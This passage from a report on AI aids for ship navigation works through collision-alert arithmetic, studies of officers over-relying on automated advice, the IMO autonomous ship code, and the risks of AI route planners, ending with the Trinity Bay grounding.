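CPA = |(3 − 3, 4 − 4)| = 0.

The ships will collide in 20 minutes. But if the other ship's speed is really 8 knots, **v** becomes (−8, −12), TCPA is 20.8 minutes and CPA is 0.28 nautical miles (about 510 metres), so an error of one knot is enough to make a near pass look like a collision.

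### How small errors become wrong alerts

The aid gives an alert when CPA and TCPA both fall below limits that somebody has set. The table shows what a one-knot error does in this encounter with two different CPA limits:

| CPA limit | True speed | Speed in the aid | True CPA | Calculated CPA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 miles | 9 knots | 8 knots | 0 | 0.28 miles | Missed alert |
| 0.25 miles | 8 knots | 9 knots | 0.28 miles | 0 | False alert |
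| 0.5 miles | 8 knots | 7 knots | 0.28 miles | 0.58 miles | Missed alert |
| 0.5 miles | 7 knots | 8 knots | 0.58 miles | 0.28 miles | False alert |

The wider limit would catch the collision course in the first row, but it would still produce both kinds of error for ships that pass farther off, and it would trigger more alerts overall.

These results come from the aid's first calculation. The aid keeps recalculating, and the same speed error matters less as the ships get closer. In the first row, the alert would come about two minutes late. In the second row, the false alert would last almost 19 minutes, nearly until the ships had passed. So for a vessel that the aid is already tracking, a small, steady speed error is more likely to cause a nuisance than a disaster.

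### How the aid chooses a manoeuvre

In the example, own ship has the other vessel on its right. Under the international collision regulations (COLREGs), it must give way and should avoid crossing ahead. These are the results of four possible actions, ignoring the time the ship takes to turn or slow down:

| Own ship's action | CPA | Own ship passes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | 0 | Collision |
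| Turn 30 degrees right | 1.58 miles | Behind |
| Turn 30 degrees left | 1.77 miles | Ahead |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.66 miles | Behind |

The left turn gives the most room but breaks the rule, so a planner needs some way to weigh one against the other. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, used a well-known research planner that tries out many combinations of course and speed. It predicts where each would take the ship and adds up seven costs, which fall into four groups:

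total cost = collision risk + breaking the COLREGs + leaving the planned course or speed + changing the previous command.

The planner recommends the manoeuvre with the lowest total and repeats the calculation every five seconds. It would not recommend the left turn if the penalty for breaking the rules were large enough. The designers choose that penalty, and an officer who sees only a recommended course can't tell how large it is.

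### Taking AIS figures at face value

On the *Royal Majesty*, a backup check failed because it used the same faulty data as the system it was checking. AIS creates a similar risk. Radar measures the other ship's position relative to own ship, but a closest point of approach (CPA) calculated from AIS uses each ship's satellite-derived position, and an error in either makes it wrong.

Suppose that in the example above, own ship's receiver places it one mile too far west, but all the speeds are right. The other ship's relative position becomes (4, 4) instead of (3, 4), so the calculated CPA is 0.8 miles even though the ships are on a collision course, while radar would still give a CPA of zero. An error of this size is realistic, because the error in the *Marco Polo*'s displayed position grew by more than a mile every hour.

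In the British and Danish investigators' joint study, nearly all users regarded radar tracking as the primary tool for avoiding collisions, and some insisted that officers should not use AIS for this. Yet one cruise ship officer said, "Probably everyone uses AIS more than they should," and DMAIB reports that some users seemed to accept the CPA and TCPA from AIS without question when judging the risk of collision. The figures were usually accurate, and users no longer thought about where they came from.

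AIS also has advantages, as it gives a ship's name and destination and can reveal vessels in the radar's blind spots. A third officer on a container ship sensibly used both by comparing each AIS target on the ECDIS with the radar target.

An AI aid could help by making that comparison continuously and warning of any mismatch. But if it merges radar, AIS and camera data into one symbol, the officer can no longer make the comparison unless the display also shows where the sources disagree. The lesson about shared inputs therefore applies to these aids, and their design could reduce the problem or make it worse.

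### Settings and alarm load

Poor default settings are harder to correct on an AI collision-avoidance aid than on an ECDIS. An officer can calculate a safety contour, but no similar formula gives the right limit for the closest point of approach (CPA), which depends on the visibility, the traffic, how quickly the ship can turn and how much room there is. A limit of one mile may suit the open sea, but in a harbour approach it would trigger an alert for almost every passing vessel.

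Alarm load will probably remain a problem too. CPA alerts are based on both ships keeping their course and speed, but many apparent conflicts end when one ship makes a routine turn, such as at a bend in a channel. In other cases, the officer has already seen the other ship and is about to give way, so the alert is correct but useless. Conflicts with traffic are more common than courses towards a rock, so any one alert is more likely to be real, but the officer still has to sort through the false and unnecessary ones.

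AI might prioritize alerts better than an ECDIS does. A program trained on past traffic could learn where ships usually turn and put the most urgent conflicts first. But it might rank a conflict too low because it predicts that a ship will turn where others usually do, and the ship doesn't. A maker that reports that its aid gives fewer alerts should also report how many real conflicts the aid ranked too low or left out.

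### Vessels the aid does not detect

When a crew muted an ECDIS alarm, a message often still appeared on the screen. If an AI aid fails to detect a small boat, it shows no symbol, CPA or message for that boat. The officer can discover the mistake only from another source, such as the radar picture or the view from the window.

The rocks and banks in the ECDIS accidents were already on the chart, whereas an AI collision-avoidance aid has to detect every vessel, perhaps in fog or against a low sun. It can report a failed camera or visibility too poor for it to work properly, but it cannot alert the crew to vessels it has not detected.

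Automation bias makes it hard for an officer to notice when an AI aid misses a boat. If the aid has marked every boat correctly for months, the officer has good reason to assume that no boats are nearby when the screen shows none.

Software updates make it harder for officers to learn an aid's weaknesses from experience. A new version may detect more vessels overall but miss some that the old one found. An officer who had learned that the aid was poor at detecting kayaks, for example, might not know whether this was still true after an update.

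### Does it help to show the reasoning?

Designers of collision-avoidance aids hope to prevent mistakes like the misreading of the *Ovit*'s "no alarms" message by showing how the aid reached its advice. Researchers call this transparency.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports the largest experiment with navigators described here. The researchers asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four displays showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. With more information, the navigators understood the situation better and reported no extra mental workload. But they took longer to understand the system's decision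 when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers urged care in using such displays when time is short.

The benefit of added information may depend on the display. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of added information on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred information that helped them predict what would happen next. However, the additions did not improve every aspect of their awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. An officer could therefore understand a recommendation better but be less likely to question it.

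Jose and colleagues instead tried explanations that compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. For example, the display might show that the proposed manoeuvre keeps a greater distance from another ship than a smaller turn would. They showed four experienced officers videos of four encounters, with two proposed comparisons in each, and asked them to accept or decline the planner's manoeuvre. The officers generally found the comparisons useful, especially when several vessels were nearby, but were less sure they had enough information to decide. Their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload.

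Four officers are too few for firm conclusions, and the method has a weakness that a larger trial would not fix. The software displays only the criterion on which the proposal most outperforms the alternative, so the officer sees the best argument for the proposal but not what the alternative does better.

Explanations also do little to reveal bad data. In this study, the planner was given the other vessels' exact positions. At sea, a wrong position would lead it to calculate a wrong CPA and present that as the reason for its advice. The explanation would be internally consistent but false, like the *Royal Majesty*'s map. Seeing the reasoning can help an officer notice that the aid has applied the wrong rule or made an odd trade-off, but the officer still needs an independent source to detect a vessel that the aid has missed or put in the wrong place.

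### Do people follow wrong advice?

The most direct evidence comes from students rather than officers. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had psychology undergraduates steer a ship past another on a computer screen. The students first learned two collision rules, one of which was to pass behind the other ship. In each of 40 encounters, an aid gave advice after 16 seconds, and they had 8 seconds to pause and choose what to do. They knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. A turn was needed in 32 encounters, and these were the results:

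| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 72 | 56 |
| Turns on which the aid was wrong | 4 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Students followed correct advice to turn | 72% | 75% |
| Students followed wrong advice to turn | 68% | 57% |

In the first experiment, the students followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. They seem to have done better in the second, but part of the difference may reflect the difficulty of the encounters rather than any skill at spotting errors. The aid made no mistakes in the easiest encounters, where students also followed it most.

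Half of the students in the second experiment also saw a confidence figure for the aid's advice, between 65 and 80 percent. The figure was lower in harder encounters, where the aid made more mistakes. Seeing it did not help students reject wrong advice. They followed 61 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 51 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the first experiment, the same students also rejected 39 percent of the correct recommendations to turn left, but only 18 percent of those to turn right. They probably rejected more left turns because turning left broke the rule about passing behind. The same person can therefore both rely too much on an aid and reject its correct advice within minutes.

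The "wrong" advice in these experiments was not always dangerous. The researchers scored each turn on safety, efficiency and the collision rules together, and the aid was wrong if it recommended the turn with the worse score. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong advice passed farther from the other ship (56 to 58 pixels on average) than those who rejected it (about 21). The experiments are good evidence that people often follow advice they should question, but not that they would have collided as a result.

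It is unclear whether officers would do better. They have years of practice and can look out of the window, but they might also have had months of correct advice before the aid's first mistake. Older research found that both experts and novices over-relied on automation.

Asking officers how much they trust an aid is a poor substitute for measuring how they use it. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation between students' trust ratings and how often they followed the advice was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in behaviour (0.45² ≈ 0.20).

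Several maritime studies rely on opinions. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed 66 people, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. The respondents looked at pictures of two encounters, decided what to do, and then saw an AI assistant's advice. They were mildly favourable but cautious, and trusted the assistant about as much in heavy traffic as in a simple encounter. Most said it had not changed their plans. But the assistant was always right and the respondents mostly were too, so the survey could not show whether they would have followed wrong advice. *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* describes a more realistic test, in which navigators in a full bridge simulator saw suggested routes on an ECDIS. They, too, were asked afterwards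 how trustworthy they found the system.

The design of the controls may matter more than officers' attitudes. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. In the set-up that Jose and colleagues studied, a supervisor could approve the planner's manoeuvre or take control of the ship. Approving was much less work, which is a reason to make choosing a different manoeuvre as easy as approving the planner's.

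### Will officers lose the skill?

The ECDIS groundings are weak evidence that officers lose skills by relying on automation. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers failed to check the position properly, but there is little sign that they had forgotten how.

Skill loss is a more plausible concern with collision advice, because an officer who always accepts a recommended manoeuvre gets no practice in choosing one. Several of the people Jirak and colleagues surveyed worried about this, particularly for junior officers. Their worry is an informed prediction, not a measured effect, and other respondents thought the assistant would give young officers confidence.

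The survey's respondents had to assess each situation before they saw the assistant's answer. As a precaution, officers could do the same on board when there is time, which would keep them in practice and give them an independent opinion to compare with the aid's.

### Other ships have intentions

Unlike a charted rock, another ship may turn at any moment, and its movements may depend on what own ship does first. The CPA formula does not account for this, and neither did the trial by Jose and colleagues, in which the other vessels moved in straight lines and never gave way.

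The officers in that trial still considered other vessels' intentions. When two vessels approached head-on, three of the four officers declined the planner's proposal. They wanted instead to contact the other vessels and make a manoeuvre that departed from the COLREGs. A planner cannot allow for an agreement between vessels unless somebody enters it. *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems* adds preliminary evidence that navigators change how they make decisions and where they direct their attention when another vessel behaves unexpectedly.

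It is harder to judge whether an officer was right to ignore a collision alert than a grounding warning. After a grounding, investigators can compare the warning with the chart. But if an officer turns because of a collision alert and the ships pass safely, nobody can be sure they would otherwise have collided. If he ignores the alert and the other ship gives way, it looks like a false alarm even if the danger was real. Officers may therefore learn the wrong lesson from experience, and makers will have trouble counting false alerts at sea.

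Avoiding a collision can also increase the risk of grounding. An aid that accounts only for traffic could recommend a turn like the one that put the *CSL Thames* aground. Jose and colleagues left grounding hazards out of their trial for simplicity, but an aid for coastal waters needs to include them. It also needs a safe depth, and if it takes that from the ECDIS, it will repeat any mistake in the setting. With the *Kaami*'s 5-metre contour, it could have treated water too shallow for the ship as room to turn.

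### What the IMO code requires

The IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It is not mandatory and covers only cargo ships. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), addresses several of the problems seen with ECDIS:

| Problem | What the code recommends |
|---|---|
| Too many alarms | One alert for each situation if practicable, and as few high-priority alerts as possible |
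| Silent failure | The system should detect when conditions are outside its design limits, and an alert should follow if it is critical to the ship's operation |
| Unclear advice | Software should be explainable for all its decisions |
| Over-reliance | Crew should be able to verify decisions and take over, with ample time and information |
| One hazard avoided, another created | Avoiding a collision should not create another intolerable risk |
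| Changes after an update | An extra survey after major changes, including updates that may affect the software's stability |

The code also recommends keeping records of automated decisions for at least 30 days, which would help accident investigators.

These are goals, and the chapters on software, alerts and navigation set no minimum detection rate or maximum number of false alerts. A system that detects when conditions are outside its design limits can also still miss a boat in ordinary conditions without detecting the miss. The code bases its approach to alarms on the existing bridge alert standard, which did not keep the number of alarms low on the two sister ships that Schliemann-Haug studied.

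It is doubtful whether the code applies to an aid that only advises a crewed bridge. The code covers individual autonomous functions even with a crew on board, and it includes technology that "augments" the crew's work. But under the code, enhanced automation alone does not make a ship autonomous. The code also applies only where the ship's country of registration considers other rules impracticable or insufficient, so two countries could treat the same aid differently.

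The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of the code by July 2030, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). It would enter into force in January 2032 at the earliest, and DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that this date may change. Before then, the IMO plans to collect operating data from ships that use the voluntary code, but it can adopt the mandatory one before it finishes.

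## Which lessons apply to AI route planning?

The most directly applicable lesson is that someone other than the planner has to check the route. There is usually time for this because a route, unlike a collision-avoidance manoeuvre, is planned before the ship sails. Planning software can prevent some of the mistakes that put ships aground, such as a carelessly dragged waypoint or a forgotten allowance for squat. But if the software is given the wrong draught or chart, the whole route may be wrong, and a check that uses the same data will miss the error.

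### How the planners work

There are three main kinds of route-planning aid. Some use machine learning, but many search through possible routes by fixed rules.

| | Automatic routing on charts | Weather and voyage optimisation | Routes learned from past tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Start and end, draught, mast height, chart data | Start and end, arrival time, forecasts, a model of the ship's fuel use | Other ships' recorded AIS positions |
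| What it optimises | Distance | Fuel, time or exposure to bad weather | Similarity to past traffic, or a score the designers choose |
| Typical hard limits | Land and water too shallow for the ship | Land, engine power, top speed, sometimes a minimum depth | Sometimes only where ships have gone before |
| What the officer receives | Waypoints and cross-track distances | A route with estimated times and fuel use, often beside an alternative | A path or a list of waypoints |

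JRC's *Navi-Planner 4000* (2018), the manual for a planning station that works with an ECDIS, describes how an automatic router keeps routes away from dangers. The officer enters a recommended safe distance and a minimum cross-track distance. An online service then looks for the shortest route that stays the recommended distance from dangers, though the route passes closer in narrower water. The service sets the cross-track distance at three-quarters of the recommended distance. If the recommended distance is 1 nautical mile, the cross-track distance is 0.75 miles, which leaves 0.25 miles between the edge of the corridor and the danger.

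If there is too little room for the minimum cross-track distance, the service plots the route anyway and still sets the cross-track distance to the minimum. If the minimum is 0.2 miles and the gap between two rocks is 0.3 miles, a route down the middle has 0.15 miles of water on each side. The corridor then overlaps each rock by 0.05 miles, or about 90 metres, so a ship could hit a rock without setting off the cross-track alarm.

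The route planner described in NAVTOR's *Simply plan your voyage from any position to any position, globally* takes the shortest route in open water but follows predefined lines along coasts, through traffic lanes and into ports. NAVTOR labels the result "SUGGESTION ONLY" and makes the mariner responsible for checking it against the latest charts and warnings. In *Auto-route*, a manual for small craft, Raymarine likewise tells users to check every leg before following it.

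Weather routing matters most on ocean passages. The review *Estimation and Optimization of Ship Fuel Consumption in Maritime* (2026) describes planners that minimise fuel use within limits on arrival time, engine power and speed. The system in *SWR-Viz* (2025) covers the sea with a mesh of points and searches it with A*, an algorithm that extends the most promising partial route first. It shows the fastest route for the forecast waves beside the shortest one, and checks for places where the waves could make the ship roll dangerously.

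The forecasts used to plan a route don't cover the whole of a long voyage. In a sample report from ABB (2025), a calculation made three days before departure uses wind and wave forecasts for about the first six days of the voyage and current forecasts for the first two. After that it uses climate averages. More than half of a two-week voyage would therefore be planned using average weather, and the crew would have good reason to recalculate the route on the way.

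Each recalculation can move the route, so an officer has to check it again, perhaps during a watch, as on the *Muros*. JRC recommends converting automatic waypoints to fixed ones once the route is finished, because later adjustments can otherwise reset them.

Planners that learn from past traffic begin with AIS records. *Data-Driven Trajectory Imputation for Vessel Mobility Analysis* (2026) describes one way to turn these records into a network. The software divides the sea into cells and links two cells if ships passed between them. For each cell it stores a median latitude and longitude, the number of AIS messages and the number of different vessels. These figures don't include the tide or the ships' draughts. The method is meant to fill gaps in recorded tracks, but Liu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Shipping map*, built a worldwide network from AIS data to plan routes automatically.

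Osaka Metropolitan University's *Experienced captains vs. conventional AI* (2026) describes a model, developed by researchers in Japan, that learns ship handling from records of real voyages, so nobody has to define correct behaviour in advance. It could learn habits that are hard to write down as rules, but training it this way also makes it harder to say which limits the model will always stay within.

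### Why the shortest route runs close to danger

The shortest way round an obstacle touches its edge, so a planner that minimises distance and treats all water beyond a certain depth as equally good will tend to route ships along that depth limit wherever a bank is in the way. *Trans-Arctic route feasibility on a pan-Arctic grid under bathymetric and sea-ice constraints* (2025) uses a yes-or-no depth limit of this kind. With the limit at 20 metres, the planner accepts a cell 21 metres deep just as it accepts one 2,000 metres deep.

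The distance saved can be tiny. Suppose a straight leg of 20 miles just touches the safety contour at its midpoint. Moving the midpoint one mile away from the bank gives:

new length = 2 × √(10² + 1²) = 20.1 miles.

At 12 knots, the extra tenth of a mile takes 30 seconds. Most officers would accept that delay to pass a mile off a bank, but a planner that minimises only distance always selects the shorter route.

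A ship at the edge of the permitted water has only the margin in the depth limit to absorb errors. If its draught is half a metre more than the officer entered, or its squat is half a metre more than expected, it loses half a metre of clearance where it has the least.

Optimisation can also steer a ship towards places where the chart overstates the depth. Suppose a ship needs 7.5 metres of water and two shoals in its way are both 7.0 metres deep, but the chart shows one at 6.5 metres and the other at 7.6. Route-planning software avoids the first and takes a short cut over the second, where the ship could run aground. An officer could do the same, but software that compares thousands of routes is more likely to find the short cut.

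Explicit margins are a fairly simple remedy for both problems. If the planner added 1.2 metres for survey error, as the chart's grade required near Guernsey, the ship would need a charted depth of 8.7 metres and the route would avoid both shoals. A minimum distance from the contour would keep the 20-mile leg off the bank.

Software may apply such margins more reliably than a busy officer. The *Commodore Clipper*'s master left out squat, but a program with squat in its formula includes it every time. Software can also redraw the limits of safe water whenever the arrival time changes, which is tedious by hand. The depth and water-level data in the new S-100 charts should make those limits more accurate.

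A planner can also treat shallow water as a growing risk instead of using a single cut-off. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) describes simulations of a 36-metre research vessel entering the Norwegian port of Kristiansund through a narrow passage with shallows on both sides. The planner uses factors including depth, distance to shore and traffic to estimate the probability of a hazardous event for each possible move. It updates the estimates and the route as another vessel moves.

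These advantages depend on the figures people enter. JRC's planner uses a single safety draught for the whole voyage, which cannot reflect changes in squat as the ship's speed changes. In *BERS* (2026), a weather-routing method for the open ocean, the shape of the route and the total voyage time determine the ship's speed, with no explicit speed cap. If a planner used the same approach in shallow water, a late departure could mean a higher speed and more squat over the same banks. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) acknowledges that including water depth in real-time planning is still difficult.

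### A track that is safe only at some tides

The *Commodore Clipper*'s accident suggests how a planner trained on past tracks could go wrong. This is an inference from the accident data, since no AI planned the ferry's route. With the ferry's draught, squat, required clearance and survey margin, the tide it needed to cross the shoal charted at 5.2 metres was:

5.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 + 1.2 − 5.2 = 3.2 metres.

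On the day of the accident the tide rose from 0.8 to 9.9 metres in 356 minutes. If it rose in a smooth curve, its height *t* minutes after low water was roughly:

height = 5.35 − 4.55 × cos(180° × *t* ÷ 356).

This gives 3.2 metres about two hours after low water. On a day with tides like these, the shoal would be unsafe about a third of the time.

The ferry's recorded tracks show that it often left its approved route in this channel, and MAIB noted that several of the shoals there are dangerous at low water but safe to cross at high water. MAIB did not publish the height of tide for each track, so it is unclear how many tracks depended on the tide. A planner trained only on positions could not distinguish crossings that depended on the tide from those that did not. If most ships crossed a shoal near high water, the planner would learn that the shoal was a normal part of the route and could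 then propose crossing it at low water.

More voyage data would not necessarily help an AI route planner. Nearly all recorded voyages end safely, so the records contain many examples of ships crossing a shoal when the tide was high enough and very few of ships running aground because it was too low.

Designers could avoid this problem by storing the height of tide and the ship's draught with every track, or by checking each learned route against the depth expected at the time of passage. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent shipping*, also checked routes in a separate step. Their system drew routes between Singapore and Rotterdam from historical data, and a manoeuvring model then evaluated their safety from the ship's motion and the movement of the water. For the Little Russel, the safety check would need the tide, draught and squat, and somebody would have to repeat it if the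 ferry ran late.

### When the planner and the checker share an error

An officer can run the ECDIS route check on a generated route, but if the check uses the planner's charts and settings, it will only find some kinds of error:

| Error | Would the same charts and settings reveal it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A leg crosses a charted bank | Yes, if somebody reads the result | A look at each leg on a detailed chart |
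| Somebody entered a draught of 5 metres instead of 6 | No | A second officer who reads the draught marks and recalculates the limit |
| The chart shows too much water over a rock | No | A newer survey |
| The planner used the tide for the wrong hour | No | A separate calculation for the expected arrival time |

The way a chart represents a danger can also cause errors in both programs. After the grounding of the cutter *Roebuck Bay*, ATSB's *Investigation finds unintended risks with ECDIS navigation* (2019) criticised the use of a single point to represent relatively large physical features on electronic charts. The cutter's route check did flag the reef. But if a planner and a checker both measure distance from the point, they could accept a route that clears the point and still crosses the reef.

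An invented example shows how much a shared error matters. Suppose a planner produces an unsafe route once in 1,000 voyages and a separate check misses 1 unsafe route in 20. If their errors are unrelated, an unsafe route gets through once in 20,000 voyages. Now suppose that half of the unsafe routes come from a wrong draught or depth that the check also uses. It misses all of these, and still misses 1 in 20 of the rest:

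share missed = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525.

An unsafe route now gets through about once in 1,900 voyages, more than ten times as often.

A second person can check the route by working out the required depth from the original figures and then looking at the whole route on detailed charts. This is more useful than a second brand of software, which might load the same official charts and copy the same draught.

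The check also has to produce results a person can read, unlike the list of more than 3,000 warnings on the *Muros*. A good AI planner would give officers even less reason to read such a list, because its routes would rarely contain a real danger. The list would be more useful if it started with the places where the ship would have the least water under its keel when it is expected to pass, and gave the clearance at each.

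Two Norwegian near misses involved Navi-Planner, although the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Use of ECDIS maps and route planning* does not mention whether an officer or the automatic router drew the routes. In one, the route ran over a bank. The crew were busy with radio calls, paperwork and ordering a pilot, and did not notice or consider the planner's alarms. The vessel stayed within its corridor and missed the bank by luck. In the other, the mate left the corridor to save time and fuel, and also narrowly missed a bank. The planner only checks water inside the corridor, so it had not checked his short cut.

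### Can AI do the checking?

AI models that interpret images could in principle check a route as a second officer would. *ENC-QA* (Pyo, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) tested ten publicly downloadable models with 77,312 questions about pictures of official US charts. In one task, which resembles a route check, the models had to name the features that a straight track on a chart crossed, entered or left. The best model was right 69.8 percent of the time.

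The models also had to judge whether a change to a chart was critical for safety. The best score was 62.7 percent, while guessing would give 50. On a linked set of cases, accuracy rose from 57.5 to 81.0 percent when the researchers supplied the relevant facts about the features and their positions. A correct but irrelevant fact lowered accuracy to 49.7 percent, so a long list of trivial warnings might confuse an AI checker as well as an officer.

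These scores are a poor guide to the best AI available, because the researchers chose fairly small models, gave them no special training and left out the leading commercial ones. The models also worked from pictures, whereas an ECDIS has the underlying data and can calculate exactly which charted objects a leg crosses. For now, AI looks more promising for ranking the warnings from an ordinary route check than for replacing the check.

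### How well have the planners been tested?

There is little public evidence of how safe generated routes are. There seem to be no published figures on how often routes from commercial planning software cross charted dangers, or on how those routes compare with experienced officers' plans for the same voyages.

Researchers often score route planners on measures that leave out some of what crews must consider. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation* (2025) describes a planner trained by trial and error on a network built from AIS tracks. The researchers compared it with other methods and with ships' historical routes on six trips in the Gulf of St. Lawrence, three of which the planner had already seen in training. The historical routes had the lowest average score. The paper attributes this to regulations, operations and cargo, which the real crews had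 to allow for but the score left out.

A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a route is better than a crew's own. *Sea captains' views on automated ship route optimization in ice-covered waters* earlier raised the underlying question of whether all the factors navigators use are available in digital form.

A more useful test would give AI planners and officers the same voyages at several states of tide, with some deliberate errors in the draught or chart. Independent navigators could then count the unsafe legs in each route without knowing whether an officer or an AI had planned it.

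### The Trinity Bay

No public accident report appears to attribute a grounding to a route generated by AI or automatic routing software. In the closest documented case, which involved a spreadsheet, the cargo ship *Trinity Bay* grounded on 19 January 2021 on Harrington Shoal, a charted danger inside Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The ship had minor damage and nobody was hurt.

ATSB's *Grounding of Trinity Bay, Harrington Shoal, Queensland, on 19 January 2021* (2023) traces the ship's route to a draft planning tool. The ship had sailed the same routes safely for ten years, but an internal audit found that its passage plans did not follow company procedure. The master obtained an Excel workbook that another ship was trying out. The user chose numbered waypoints from a list, and the workbook filled in their coordinates and calculated the courses and distances. The master believed the company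 had approved the waypoints, and spent about 30 hours making six new plans.

The master had received two workbooks, one for each direction of travel. Both contained waypoints numbered 97 and 98, but with different coordinates. The leg between them passed the shoal safely in one workbook, but the master used the other, in which the leg ran over the shoal.

When entering the route on the ship's electronic chart, the master checked that each waypoint was in safe water but did not check the legs between them. The electronic chart was not an ECDIS and had no automatic route check. Nobody else checked the legs, and nobody drew the new route on the paper charts, which were the ship's official means of navigation.

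The chief mate, who was on watch, had some warning that the plan was wrong. One of the plan's radar distances did not fit the route, and a navigation mark looked closer than usual. But the ship was on the line shown on the electronic chart, and the master's orders were to follow that line where it differed from the old one on paper, so the mate carried on.

The traffic service ashore also received three alerts about the ship in the 11 minutes before it grounded, but the operator acknowledged them without investigating. A software fault was producing false alerts, and 42 of the 80 alerts the operator received in under two and a half hours that morning were false.

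The *Trinity Bay*'s officers trusted a tool that was wrong, whereas the officers of the *Muros* had a correct warning and did not read it. The *Trinity Bay* accident is poor evidence about the accuracy of AI planners, because the workbook contained no depths and a planner with chart data would probably have avoided the shoal. It is better evidence of how people treat a plan that looks finished. The master assumed somebody had already checked the waypoints, and an officer could easily assume the same about a route from an AI planner.
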